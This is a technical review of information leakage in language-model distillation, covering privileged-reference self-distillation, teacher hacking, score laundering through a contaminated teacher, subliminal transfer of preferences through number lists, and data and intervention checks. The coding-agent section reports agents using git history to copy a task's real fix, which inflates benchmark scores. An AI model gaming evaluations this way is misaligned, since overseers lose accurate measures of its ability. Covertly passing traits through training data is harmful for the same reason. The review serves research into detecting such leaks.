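Suppose a wrong response contains a token to which the student gave probability 0.6 and the teacher 0.3. The ratio is 0.5, which the negative sign of $A$ inverts to 2 and the clip function then limits to 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the starting value, the token gets 10% more blame than it would under GRPO. The reference can't turn blame into credit, and it affects only tokens that the student wrote. A phrase to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does could still get slightly more credit if it appeared in a correct response, but a student without a reference would rarely write "the reference solution".

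After 200 training steps, RLSD averaged 56.2% on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% for the starting model. RLSD also beat GRPO trained for 400 steps. The gain is surprisingly large for so small a change. In the settings Yang and colleagues report, the reference changes a token's credit by at most 10%, and $\lambda$ falls to zero by step 50, after which RLSD is the same as GRPO. The results also come from only one model.

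Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, tested the same methods on two smaller models from that family, training for 50 steps on geometry problems. OPSD and SDPO both lowered average accuracy below that of the starting model. With OPSD, the 2B model's average fell from 39.7% to 35.0%. RLSD did slightly worse than GRPO on the 2B model, averaging 41.0% against 41.2% (the paper's table gives RLSD's average as 40.1%, but its five scores average 41.0%). On the 4B model, RLSD was about one point ahead of GRPO. Heakl and colleagues think the losses from OPSD and SDPO confirm leakage, but a drop in accuracy alone can't distinguish leakage from the other explanations.

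Heakl and colleagues' own method, CEPO, replaces the student's probability in the ratio with that of a second teacher, which sees a wrong answer from one of the student's failed attempts. A filler word is about equally likely under both teachers, so its ratio stays near 1. A step that fits only the correct answer gets more credit. CEPO averaged 43.4% with the 2B model and 60.6% with the 4B model, the best result at both sizes. However, they used a learning rate for CEPO five times as high as their standard setting, which could explain part of the lead in such short runs.

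Other repairs keep the teacher as a target but change what the student must match. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes AR-OPD, which splits the target into an anchor and a residual. The anchor is a set of predictions close enough to the student's own for it to learn. The residual is the further shift from seeing all the privileged information, and AR-OPD adds only a controlled amount of it to the anchor. This reduced shortcuts, such as appeals to an unseen solution, by 21.7%, so most of them remained.

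Purified OPSD tries to remove the part of the signal that comes from shortcuts in the reference. Li and colleagues describe its correction as based on pointwise mutual information, which compares a token's probability under two conditions. In logarithms this is a subtraction, so equal probabilities from two teachers cancel out. For example, if one teacher was given the problem and the answer and the other only the answer, the subtraction would remove the signal for words that the answer alone makes likely. It would also remove the signal for useful words that happened to be equally likely under both teachers.

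Many other variants train only on selected tokens. Li and colleagues tried restricting the loss to the most likely words, to positions where the teacher favoured the student's choice, and to positions where the student was uncertain, but none of these helped consistently across models. Stopping early is a simpler remedy, since accuracy peaked after 10 to 20 steps in Yang and colleagues' experiments and at about step 50 in some of Zhao and colleagues' runs. The best stopping point varies between set-ups, so developers need a separate set of problems to find it. Zhang and colleagues set aside 192.

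## Experiments on other by-products of the teacher

Even without the reference answer in its prompt, the teacher produces text and probabilities that reflect its mistakes, the facts it has memorized, and sometimes its preferences. A student can pick up any of these without seeing an answer.

### Drifting from the truth toward the teacher

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can match its teacher better while getting worse at the task. Normally this can't be measured because the ideal probabilities for every possible response are unknown, so they used a third model, the oracle, as the ground truth. In the main experiment, on summarizing news articles, the oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. The teacher and student both trained first on the oracle's summaries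 of 25,000 articles. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on teacher-written summaries of 200,000 articles.

Over 50 passes through this fixed set, the student kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out articles. Its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew, which Tiapkin and colleagues call teacher hacking. Teacher hacking didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, and it wasn't a problem in the first one to three passes over the fixed set.

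Another experiment varied the diversity of the data. One version used a fifth of the articles with five summaries of each, which kept the dataset the same size. The training loss and the student's distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Collecting two or three summaries of every article brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

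Repetition of the same data looks like a more likely cause of "teacher hacking" than the student exploiting the teacher's flaws, which is what the name suggests. If exploitation were the main problem, students that matched the teacher more closely should drift further from the oracle. But students trained on fresh summaries matched the teacher better than those trained on the fixed set, and they also stayed closer to the oracle. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the fixed-set students' distance from the teacher on held-out articles kept falling, though more slowly than with fresh data. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest watching for that slowdown, since developers have no oracle to consult.

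Any flaws the student picks up here come from its training target, the teacher's output probabilities. The student is learning how the teacher writes in general, so "copying an answer" is a poor description.

### Memorized answers in the probabilities

A teacher's probabilities for one example can reveal what it memorized about another. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher, the language model GPT-2, to memorize 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes, so there was no rule to learn. They then trained a second GPT-2 on some of the sequences with soft labels (the teacher's probabilities for every class) and tested it on the rest. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the unseen ones, respectively, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

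A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights $w$ and chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, $z = w \cdot x$. According to Behrens and Zdeborová, such a teacher can memorize random labels for about 3,100 inputs. If it memorizes 2,500 and the student receives 2,000 of these with their scores, each score gives the student one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights. The student can then solve for the weights and classify the other 500 inputs exactly as the teacher does. The 2,000 labels alone would not help with the other 500, because the labels are random.

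How much leaks depends on the temperature $\tau$, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

For scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 10 gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the first probability is almost exactly 1, so the probabilities show little more than which class scored highest.

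Behrens and Zdeborová varied the temperature with a teacher that had memorized 3,830 sums modulo 113 but had not yet learned the rule for adding. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough examples correctly answered every sum from the teacher's training set that had been withheld from them. On sums outside that set, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, some students learned the rule that the teacher had not. The detail in a teacher's outputs that passes on what it memorized can therefore also pass on its failure to generalize.

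In these experiments, the trace is in the teacher's output probabilities. The student never sees the withheld answers, but it can reconstruct enough of the teacher to produce them.

### Laundering a benchmark

The same kind of leak can inflate test scores. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA Diamond until it answered 95% of them correctly. The teacher and student were both BERT models with only two layers, far too small for graduate-level science. The student then trained on a different dataset, of medical exam questions, using the loss

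$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{true labels}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher's outputs count. They repeated this with a reading-comprehension dataset, and with a second benchmark, MMLU-Redux, in place of GPQA. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. Guessing gets about 25% on both tests.

| Training of the student | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
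|---|---|---|
| No contaminated teacher | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Contaminated teacher, medical questions | 73.9 | 62.3 |
| Contaminated teacher, reading comprehension | 69.2 | 47.1 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA at the time and OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%. The student reached 48.5% even with $\alpha = 0.1$, where the true labels dominate the loss.

Similar questions in the training data can't explain most of this. Mansurov and colleagues found 47 pairs of fairly similar questions between the medical dataset and GPQA, but only 2 between the reading-comprehension dataset and GPQA, and the student still scored 69.2% when trained on the latter. The Llama models' scores of 30% to 39% on GPQA are harder to interpret because there is no score for the same models trained without a contaminated teacher.

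The trace is again in the teacher's output probabilities, this time on questions unrelated to the test. The student reproduces answers that the teacher memorized, so "copying an answer" describes the outcome fairly well, but those answers appear nowhere in the student's input. A developer who doesn't know what the teacher was trained on could cause this by accident, and a search for test questions in the student's training text would find nothing.

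### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits through data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any response that contains anything else.
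3. A student, which is the same model without the prompt, trains on the numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of responses that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The trace is a pattern in the numbers in the target text. The student isn't copying an answer, because the data contains no statement about animals.

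Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average shift that the teacher's prompt causes in the model's internal activations. When they added this shift to a model without the prompt, the numbers it produced also passed on the preference. Removing the shift from the prompted teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. The student learned a similar shift during training, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. The shift affects both what the model writes about animals and, through quirks of that model's weights, which numbers it produces, so a student that learns the shift in order to predict the numbers also learns the preference.

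Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the rank of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The rank sets the size of that addition. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. For example, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% with an empty prompt.

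Lawrence Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, disputes the role of rank. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank and used up to a million examples, the preference appeared at every rank and also when all the weights were trained. The variety of the data mattered more than the number of training steps. Training on 10,000 examples up to 40 times transferred less of the preference than training on 25,800 different examples twice. Diverse data prevented the drift in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment but strengthened the transfer here, so it is not a general remedy for by-products.

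The teacher can leave a trace by choosing the training examples, even if it doesn't write them. Feng also reproduced a method that uses ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The teacher scores each pair by how much a prompt about loving owls strengthens its preference for the better response, and the student trains only on the top 5% of pairs. A student trained on these pairs mentioned owls more often.

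A student that mentions owls after learning from a teacher that loves them may have acquired only the concept and not the preference, a caveat from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that applies to most of these results.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that transfer should occur when teacher and student start from the same weights, and their attempts to transfer traits between different models mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required because the same numbers would otherwise correspond to different preferences in the two models.

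Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose training histories are public. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column gives the median increase among only the students counted.

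| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

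In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, but sharing one makes transfer through numbers much stronger and more reliable. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined, so ordinary distillation might produce weaker transfer.

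Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced numbers written by an unbiased model with random draws that matched only the biased teacher's number frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. Traits may also transfer better between models through richer text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that natural language can carry a trait from one architecture to another.

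On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, gave a different result. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the target animal, but a preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in their main comparison.

The trace here is in the teacher's output probabilities, and some of it is easy to see. Words related to the animal appeared among the biased teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a loss based on those ten tokens, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student shared a base model, but there was almost none from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the student's text can't remove such a signal, just as it couldn't remove the cause of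 the phantom references to a solution.

### Coding agents that find the fix

Transcripts of coding agents can explicitly contain the answer to a task. Developers often build training tasks by restoring software to a version from before a bug was fixed. If the version history still includes later changes, the agent can look up the fix with `git log` and `git show`.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case. The agent searched the history for the bug's issue number, found a change with the same repair, and copied it almost line for line. The paper notes that a human developer would reasonably do the same to understand a bug that had come back.

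Such leaks can raise test scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing later changes from the history. None scored higher after the clean-up. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash 2.0. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public environments for another benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, can also retain later changes.

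These leaks occur during testing, but a teacher's transcript could also contain one. The output of `git log` would be part of the student's input, while the command and the edits that follow would be targets. The student could learn to search the history and copy any fix it finds. This habit would be useless on a new bug because the history would contain no fix.

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Lego* that their teacher, a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, looked up fixes in the repository history while generating training transcripts. They removed later changes from real repositories and the whole history from those with artificial bugs. After this, the teacher's rate of usable solutions on 100 tasks fell only from 31% to 30%, so the leak probably contributed few of the successful transcripts.

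Students trained on the cleaned transcripts still benefited from leaks at test time. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when the test environment contained the fixes and 52.6% when it didn't. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 44.4% and 42.2%, respectively. A student can therefore use a leak without having trained on transcripts that contain one. It might have learned to consult the history during earlier training, or from harmless searches in the cleaned transcripts.

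Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, took the stricter approach of disabling `git log` and `git show` while collecting transcripts, so that the teacher couldn't use them to look up fixes.

These studies give good evidence that teachers' transcripts contain leaks and that agents use leaks in tests, but none shows that a student learned the habit from leaky transcripts. Showing that would require training one student on transcripts with the leak and another on clean transcripts of the same tasks, then comparing how often each searches the history and how well each does when the history contains no fix.

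Agent transcripts also contain the teacher's earlier turns, much as driving recordings contain the driver's earlier actions. Tao and colleagues left the teacher's failed steps, such as invalid commands, in the student's input but stopped training the student to produce them. This raised the larger student's score from 50.4% to 52.6% and the smaller one's from 40.2% to 42.2%. Imitating the failed steps evidently does some harm, but the experiment didn't measure whether students repeat the previous turn, as the copying car does.

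## Checks on the data before training

Developers can find many leaks in the training data before they train a student. The simplest check is to ask where each part of the input came from.

### Auditing each field

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". It recommends recording when each piece of data became available and training a model only on what it could have had at the moment of prediction. For imitation, this means checking whether each input field existed before the teacher decided and whether it will exist when the student is used.

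The audit takes time from someone who knows how the data was produced, but no computing. It would have caught the driving command in nuScenes that Zhai and colleagues computed from the car's future path. It would also catch a bug fix left in a repository's history, because the history won't contain the fix when the student works on a new bug.

The brake light on the dashboard passes, though, because it shows what the driver did just before the current decision, and the student's car will have one too. The previous action and the car's speed pass for the same reason. To catch these fields, the auditor also has to ask who will produce the value in use, since the expert produced it in the recordings but the student will produce it on the road. Asking this also leads the auditor to flag the speed, which any driver needs, so an audit can identify a suspect field without settling whether to remove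 it.

DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide for people who test datasets, also treats deciding whether a feature is legitimate as a judgement that requires domain knowledge. In one of its examples, a model relies on an overlay on a display instead of the target. An audit that lists the input as "camera image" would miss the overlay, so images and free text need a closer look than numbers in a table.

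### Sepsis scores and doctors' orders

An audit also depends on choosing the right cut-off time. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Researchers usually test such models on the scores from before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. That cut-off allows earlier antibiotic orders as inputs, even though an order may show that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The model can therefore score well by using evidence of doctors' decisions, even though it is built to predict an illness and not to imitate doctors.

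*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The table shows how the model did with three cut-offs, with accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

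| Scores counted | Accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors acted. Its accuracy also depended on the type of order used as the cut-off. It was 0.61 for fluids but only 0.53 for a blood culture, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes one of the researchers, an intensive-care doctor, as saying that doctors still miss many patients with sepsis. A model could help those patients most, but they are less likely to have orders it could use.

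Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the earlier cut-off leaves less data, not because the model loses access to doctors' orders. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders of any kind on record by the first order, compared with 79 by the time of the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Since a drop of 0.09 can occur in a model that doesn't use orders, about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may come from losing them. This split is rough, since nursing scores may also reflect suspicion of sepsis.

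In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that hospitals with other workflows had published positive results with the same model. The study's scores date from 2018 to 2020, and Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also adopted the international definition of sepsis. But a new definition would not by itself remove doctors' orders from the inputs. In 2026, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* still called the effect of Epic's model in hospitals difficult to evaluate.

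Kamran and colleagues needed a finished model to measure accuracy, but an auditor could have found the problem from the timestamps alone, which show that doctors placed most orders before patients met the criteria for the illness. This check mainly requires recording when doctors acted as well as when patients met the criteria.

### Predicting the decision from one field

A partial-input baseline is a simple model that sees only the suspect part of the input. If it predicts the teacher's decision much better than guessing, that part leaks information about the decision. The best-known example is from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reported that a simple classifier could label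 about 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of the MultiNLI dataset correctly from the hypothesis alone, while guessing gets about a third right. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using "nobody" in contradictions.

This test takes little compute, since the model can be small. Zhai and colleagues ran a test of this kind for driving when they built a planner without cameras. In imitation, however, a high score is often a false alarm. The previous action alone predicts 99% of the frames in the traffic-light recording because drivers rarely change what they are doing, which is not a fault in the data. It is more useful to count the frames in which the expert's action differs from the previous one, which requires no training. These frames are the evidence against copying, and the recording has one in 99.

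A low score doesn't prove that the data are clean. Suppose every premise contains a mark, A or B, and every hypothesis contains a mark, C or D. The label is "implies" for the pairs AC and BD and "contradicts" for AD and BC. Neither mark predicts the label on its own, but together they determine it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built datasets with patterns of this sort that no partial-input model could detect. They also found such patterns in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise, it solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard.

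The simulated robots of Wen and colleagues pose the same problem. Their previous action can be inferred only from two observations together, so a baseline that saw one observation at a time would miss this trace.

### Explanations that give away the label

Researchers have adapted the partial-input test to written explanations. One way to judge whether a model has explained its answer well is to see whether the explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict that answer. An explanation that simply states the answer does very well on this test. In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then work out separately how much the leaking and the non-leaking explanations help, and average the two:

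$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The plain average gain is 27 points, but the corrected score is 15. The correction keeps leaking explanations from dominating the score just because there are more of them, although they still carry half the weight.

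A later metric, *REV* (2022), measures what an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. *RORA* (2024) identifies words from which a small model can guess the label, then measures what the explanation contributes without relying on those words.

A full reasoning text ends with its answer, so the test has to use only the beginning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models the opening parts of correct solutions by 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weak models then got the right answer. On the MATH competition problems, the weak models succeeded 60.0% of the time on average with openings by Kimi-K2-Thinking, the highest figure of the 12. Without the openings that already contained the answer, the figure fell to 43.1% and Kimi-K2-Thinking dropped to sixth place.

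None of the other models moved more than two places on MATH. Openings can therefore help a reader without stating the answer, as the opening of a good derivation should. So a test that flagged every opening that lets a weak model finish the problem would reject some of the best training texts.

### Searching text for the answer

To find those stated answers in MATH, Roytburg and colleagues used string rules that look for the correct answer in a box, after "therefore", after phrases such as "the answer is", or standing alone as a result. Boxed answers made up 46.8% of the matches. For GPQA and a set of law-school admission puzzles (LSAT), where answers are single letters, they used a 12-billion-parameter language model. Given one sentence and some context, it outputs the letter that the sentence gives as the answer, or "N" if there is none. They checked both detectors against sentences they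 had labelled by hand.

| Problems | Detector | Sentences labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | String rules | 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Model judge | 37 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LSAT | Model judge | 68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that state the answer, recall is the share of all answer-stating sentences that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The string rules rarely flag a sentence wrongly but miss about a quarter of the stated answers. They take almost no compute, while the judge needs a pass through a language model for every sentence.

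The samples are small, and only seven of the GPQA sentences stated an answer. The judge found six of them and wrongly flagged three of the other 30. Even a 10% error rate matters here, because the detector must locate the first appearance of the answer, and a single early false alarm would misplace it. If a text contained ten sentences this ambiguous before its real answer, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65%.

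Results from different detectors are hard to compare. Roytburg and colleagues found that the answer to a MATH problem typically first appeared 87% of the way through a correct solution. In the answer-blind texts of Lee and colleagues, the median was 59%. The two studies used different models and problems, and they also detected answers differently. Lee and colleagues counted any mention of the correct answer, while Roytburg and colleagues mostly required wording that commits to it. A rate of early answers is therefore informative only when compared with the same detector's rate on answer-blind texts.

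The matched texts of Lee and colleagues allow that comparison. The table gives the percentage of texts that mention the correct answer within each opening stretch.

| Opening stretch | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 characters | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| First 5% | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| First 20% | 47.4 | 26.6 |
| First 8,000 characters | 59.0 | 38.3 |

The usual cut-off of 20% is a poor filter for single texts. It would discard more than a quarter of the answer-blind texts, which did no harm in training, and keep more than half of the answer-conditioned ones. A cut-off of 5% catches nearly as many answer-conditioned texts with half the false alarms. Lee and colleagues didn't train students on texts filtered this way, so it is unclear whether the 5% cut-off would also repair more of the damage.

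Programs are easier to check than most mathematical answers because they are longer and less likely to match by chance. A word-for-word fragment of the reference solution appeared in the reasoning of 92.1% of the answer-conditioned coding texts and 12.2% of the answer-blind texts.

Searching for phrases that refer to the hidden material is less reliable. Chen and colleagues searched their research proposals for wording such as "according to the criteria" and also read all 50 proposals from each prompt. They had to read them because some of the flagged proposals used "criterion" only in its ordinary academic sense.

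They also measured how much the wording of each proposal overlapped with a reference based on the real paper. The unprotected prompt, which leaked openly every time, had the lowest overlap (0.147). The prompt that presented the criteria as the model's own knowledge had no visible leaks but one of the two highest overlaps (0.193). Higher overlap could simply mean better proposals, so neither visible leaks nor overlap shows how much the model took from the criteria.

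### Why a correctness filter finds nothing

Most developers already check reasoning texts for a correct final answer. This check can't detect answer-conditioning, because it covers only the result. In Lee and colleagues' work, every text in both sets passed it, including the set that weakened the student. Their programming experiment tested only the finished program, not the reasoning that led to it.

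Giving the generator the right answer also stops the filter from removing texts that state an answer before any reasoning, because that answer is then always right. A higher pass rate after adding hints therefore doesn't show that the reasoning has improved.

### Predicting the loss from a change in habit

Patterns across a generator's texts can indicate the damage even when individual texts don't. Lee and colleagues had each model solve the same problems with and without seeing the answer, and measured how much seeing it raised the answer-first rate. They compared this increase with the accuracy each model lost on MATH-500 when trained on the answer-conditioned texts instead of the answer-blind ones. For four of the models, they recorded a prediction before testing the trained students.

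| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | – | 16.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | – | 29.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | – | 7.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 0.2 |
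| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 2.1 |

Across the eight models, the correlation is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99. As a rule of thumb from a straight-line fit, accuracy falls by about one point for each extra point of answer-first rate.

All four predictions were too low, by 2.3 points on average. Lee and colleagues note that each fell within its expected range, but that range was about 9 points either way, so this alone is not a demanding test. A better comparison is with a forecaster who ignores the answer-first rate and always predicts the average loss of the first four models, 13.5 points. That forecaster would have been wrong by 6.6 points on average. (One of the paper's tables lists GLM-Z1-9B with the models used for fitting, while another lists it as a prediction.)

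Starting accuracy could also explain the relation, since models that started with higher accuracy tended to lose more of it (a correlation of 0.76). After adjusting for starting accuracy, the answer-first rate still correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.91. The exact strength is uncertain because there were only eight models, five of them from the Qwen and DeepSeek-Qwen lines.

Phi-4-reasoning would have been the hardest test of the relation, with a 45.5-point rise in answer-first rate and a predicted loss of 47.4. But both of its students collapsed, so the relation is untested for rises above 27 points.

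The rule of thumb also works less well outside the set-up it came from. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to derive the solution before revealing the answer, the answer-first rate rose 9.4 points to 36.0%. By the rule, the student should have lost about 9 points, but it lost 4.3. For texts by Llama-Nemotron-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, the rule comes fairly close to what a Qwen3-8B student lost. But for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on Qwen3-8B's texts, it gives a loss of about 21 points, roughly three times the average loss over three runs, which varied widely.

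The drop in score also depends on the kind of test. The same texts, with the same rise in answer-first rate, lowered Qwen3-8B's score far more on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. A developer can use the measure to compare generators for one kind of task, but the predicted number of points lost applies only to tests like MATH-500.

The measure requires correct answers and two sets of generated solutions, but no training. Lee and colleagues say a small sample is enough, but that seems optimistic for telling similar generators apart. With 100 problems and rates like Qwen3-8B's, the 95% margin of error on the rise is about 13 points either way, too wide to distinguish a rise of 9 points from one of 21. With all 935 problems, the margin is about 4 points.

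A generator could also harm its student without stating the answer early. It might steer each step toward a known result and mention that result only at the end, which would hardly change its answer-first rate. Results from the prompts with neutral instructions weakly suggest this, since their students still scored about a point below the answer-blind student.

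## Tests on the trained student

Some leaks get past every check on the data, so developers have to look for them in the trained student. The most direct way is an intervention test, in which developers change the suspected trace, keep the rest of the input fixed, and measure how far the student's output follows the change.

### Changing the trace by hand

A full intervention test has five steps.

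1. Collect inputs that contain the suspected trace and record the student's outputs.
2. Remove the trace, for example by masking it, and measure accuracy again.
3. Randomise it by giving each input the trace from another input.
4. Set it to a chosen wrong value and count how often the output matches that value.
5. As a control, make a similar change to a part of the input that shouldn't matter.

Suppose a student is trained on four-option questions, and every training input has a note in the margin giving the teacher's choice. The trained student scores 95% with the note and 60% without it. When the note names a wrong option, the student picks that option 80% of the time.

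The 95% is no evidence of copying, because a student that knew the subject and ignored the note could score as well. The drop to 60% shows that removing the note matters, but not why. The 80% shows that the student follows what the note says. It would have picked some of those wrong options anyway. Without a note it is wrong 40% of the time, and if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it picks any particular one 13.3% of the time. Among the other questions, the share that the note switches is

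$$\frac{0.80 - 0.133}{1 - 0.133} \approx 0.77$$

If the student copied the note on a random 77% of questions and used its own knowledge on the rest, it would score about 91% with correct notes. It actually scored 95%, which suggests that it copies correct notes more often than wrong ones.

Now take a second student that also scores 95% with the note and 60% without it. When the note is wrong, it still scores 95% and picks the planted option only about 2% of the time, so it isn't copying the note. Every training input had a note, so an empty margin is unfamiliar, and that alone lowers its accuracy. A test that only removed the note would give both students the same result.

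In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call a wrong hint a stricter test than removing the hint. Randomising the input has a similar advantage, because every value the student sees occurs in real data. Lee used randomising on the drone that copied its last command. The combination of inputs can still be unfamiliar, for instance when a speed reading of zero accompanies images of a moving road.

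Researchers who plant a trace themselves can prevent some of this during training. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted pairs of made-up words in movie reviews and online comments, and the order of the two words determined the label. They also scattered single words from the pairs through ordinary training examples so that the words wouldn't be unusual.

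The conclusion can depend on which wrong value the test uses. When Tang and colleagues set the speed reading to zero, the error grew about ninefold for both VAD and their own planner. With a reading of 100 metres per second (360 km/h), VAD's error grew 24-fold and their planner's 11-fold, but this apparent advantage is at a speed no car reaches in city traffic. When the reading was 50% too high or too low, their planner's error grew slightly more than VAD's in relative terms. In the Bench2Drive simulator, neither planner completed any route successfully with the 100 m/s reading.

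An intervention test, like an audit of the data, can't show whether a student should be using an input. The test also works only if the student's input contains a trace. When only the teacher saw the answer, the nearest equivalent is a reference-free control.

### Held-out scores and deployed scores

Held-out teacher data come from the same process as the training data, so the trace predicts the teacher's decision equally well in both. De Haan and colleagues say this is why misleading correlations do no harm in ordinary supervised learning, where training and test conditions match. A larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of how well copying works on the teacher's data. As Wen and colleagues note, the held-out score can even improve, so the usual warning sign of overfitting is missing.

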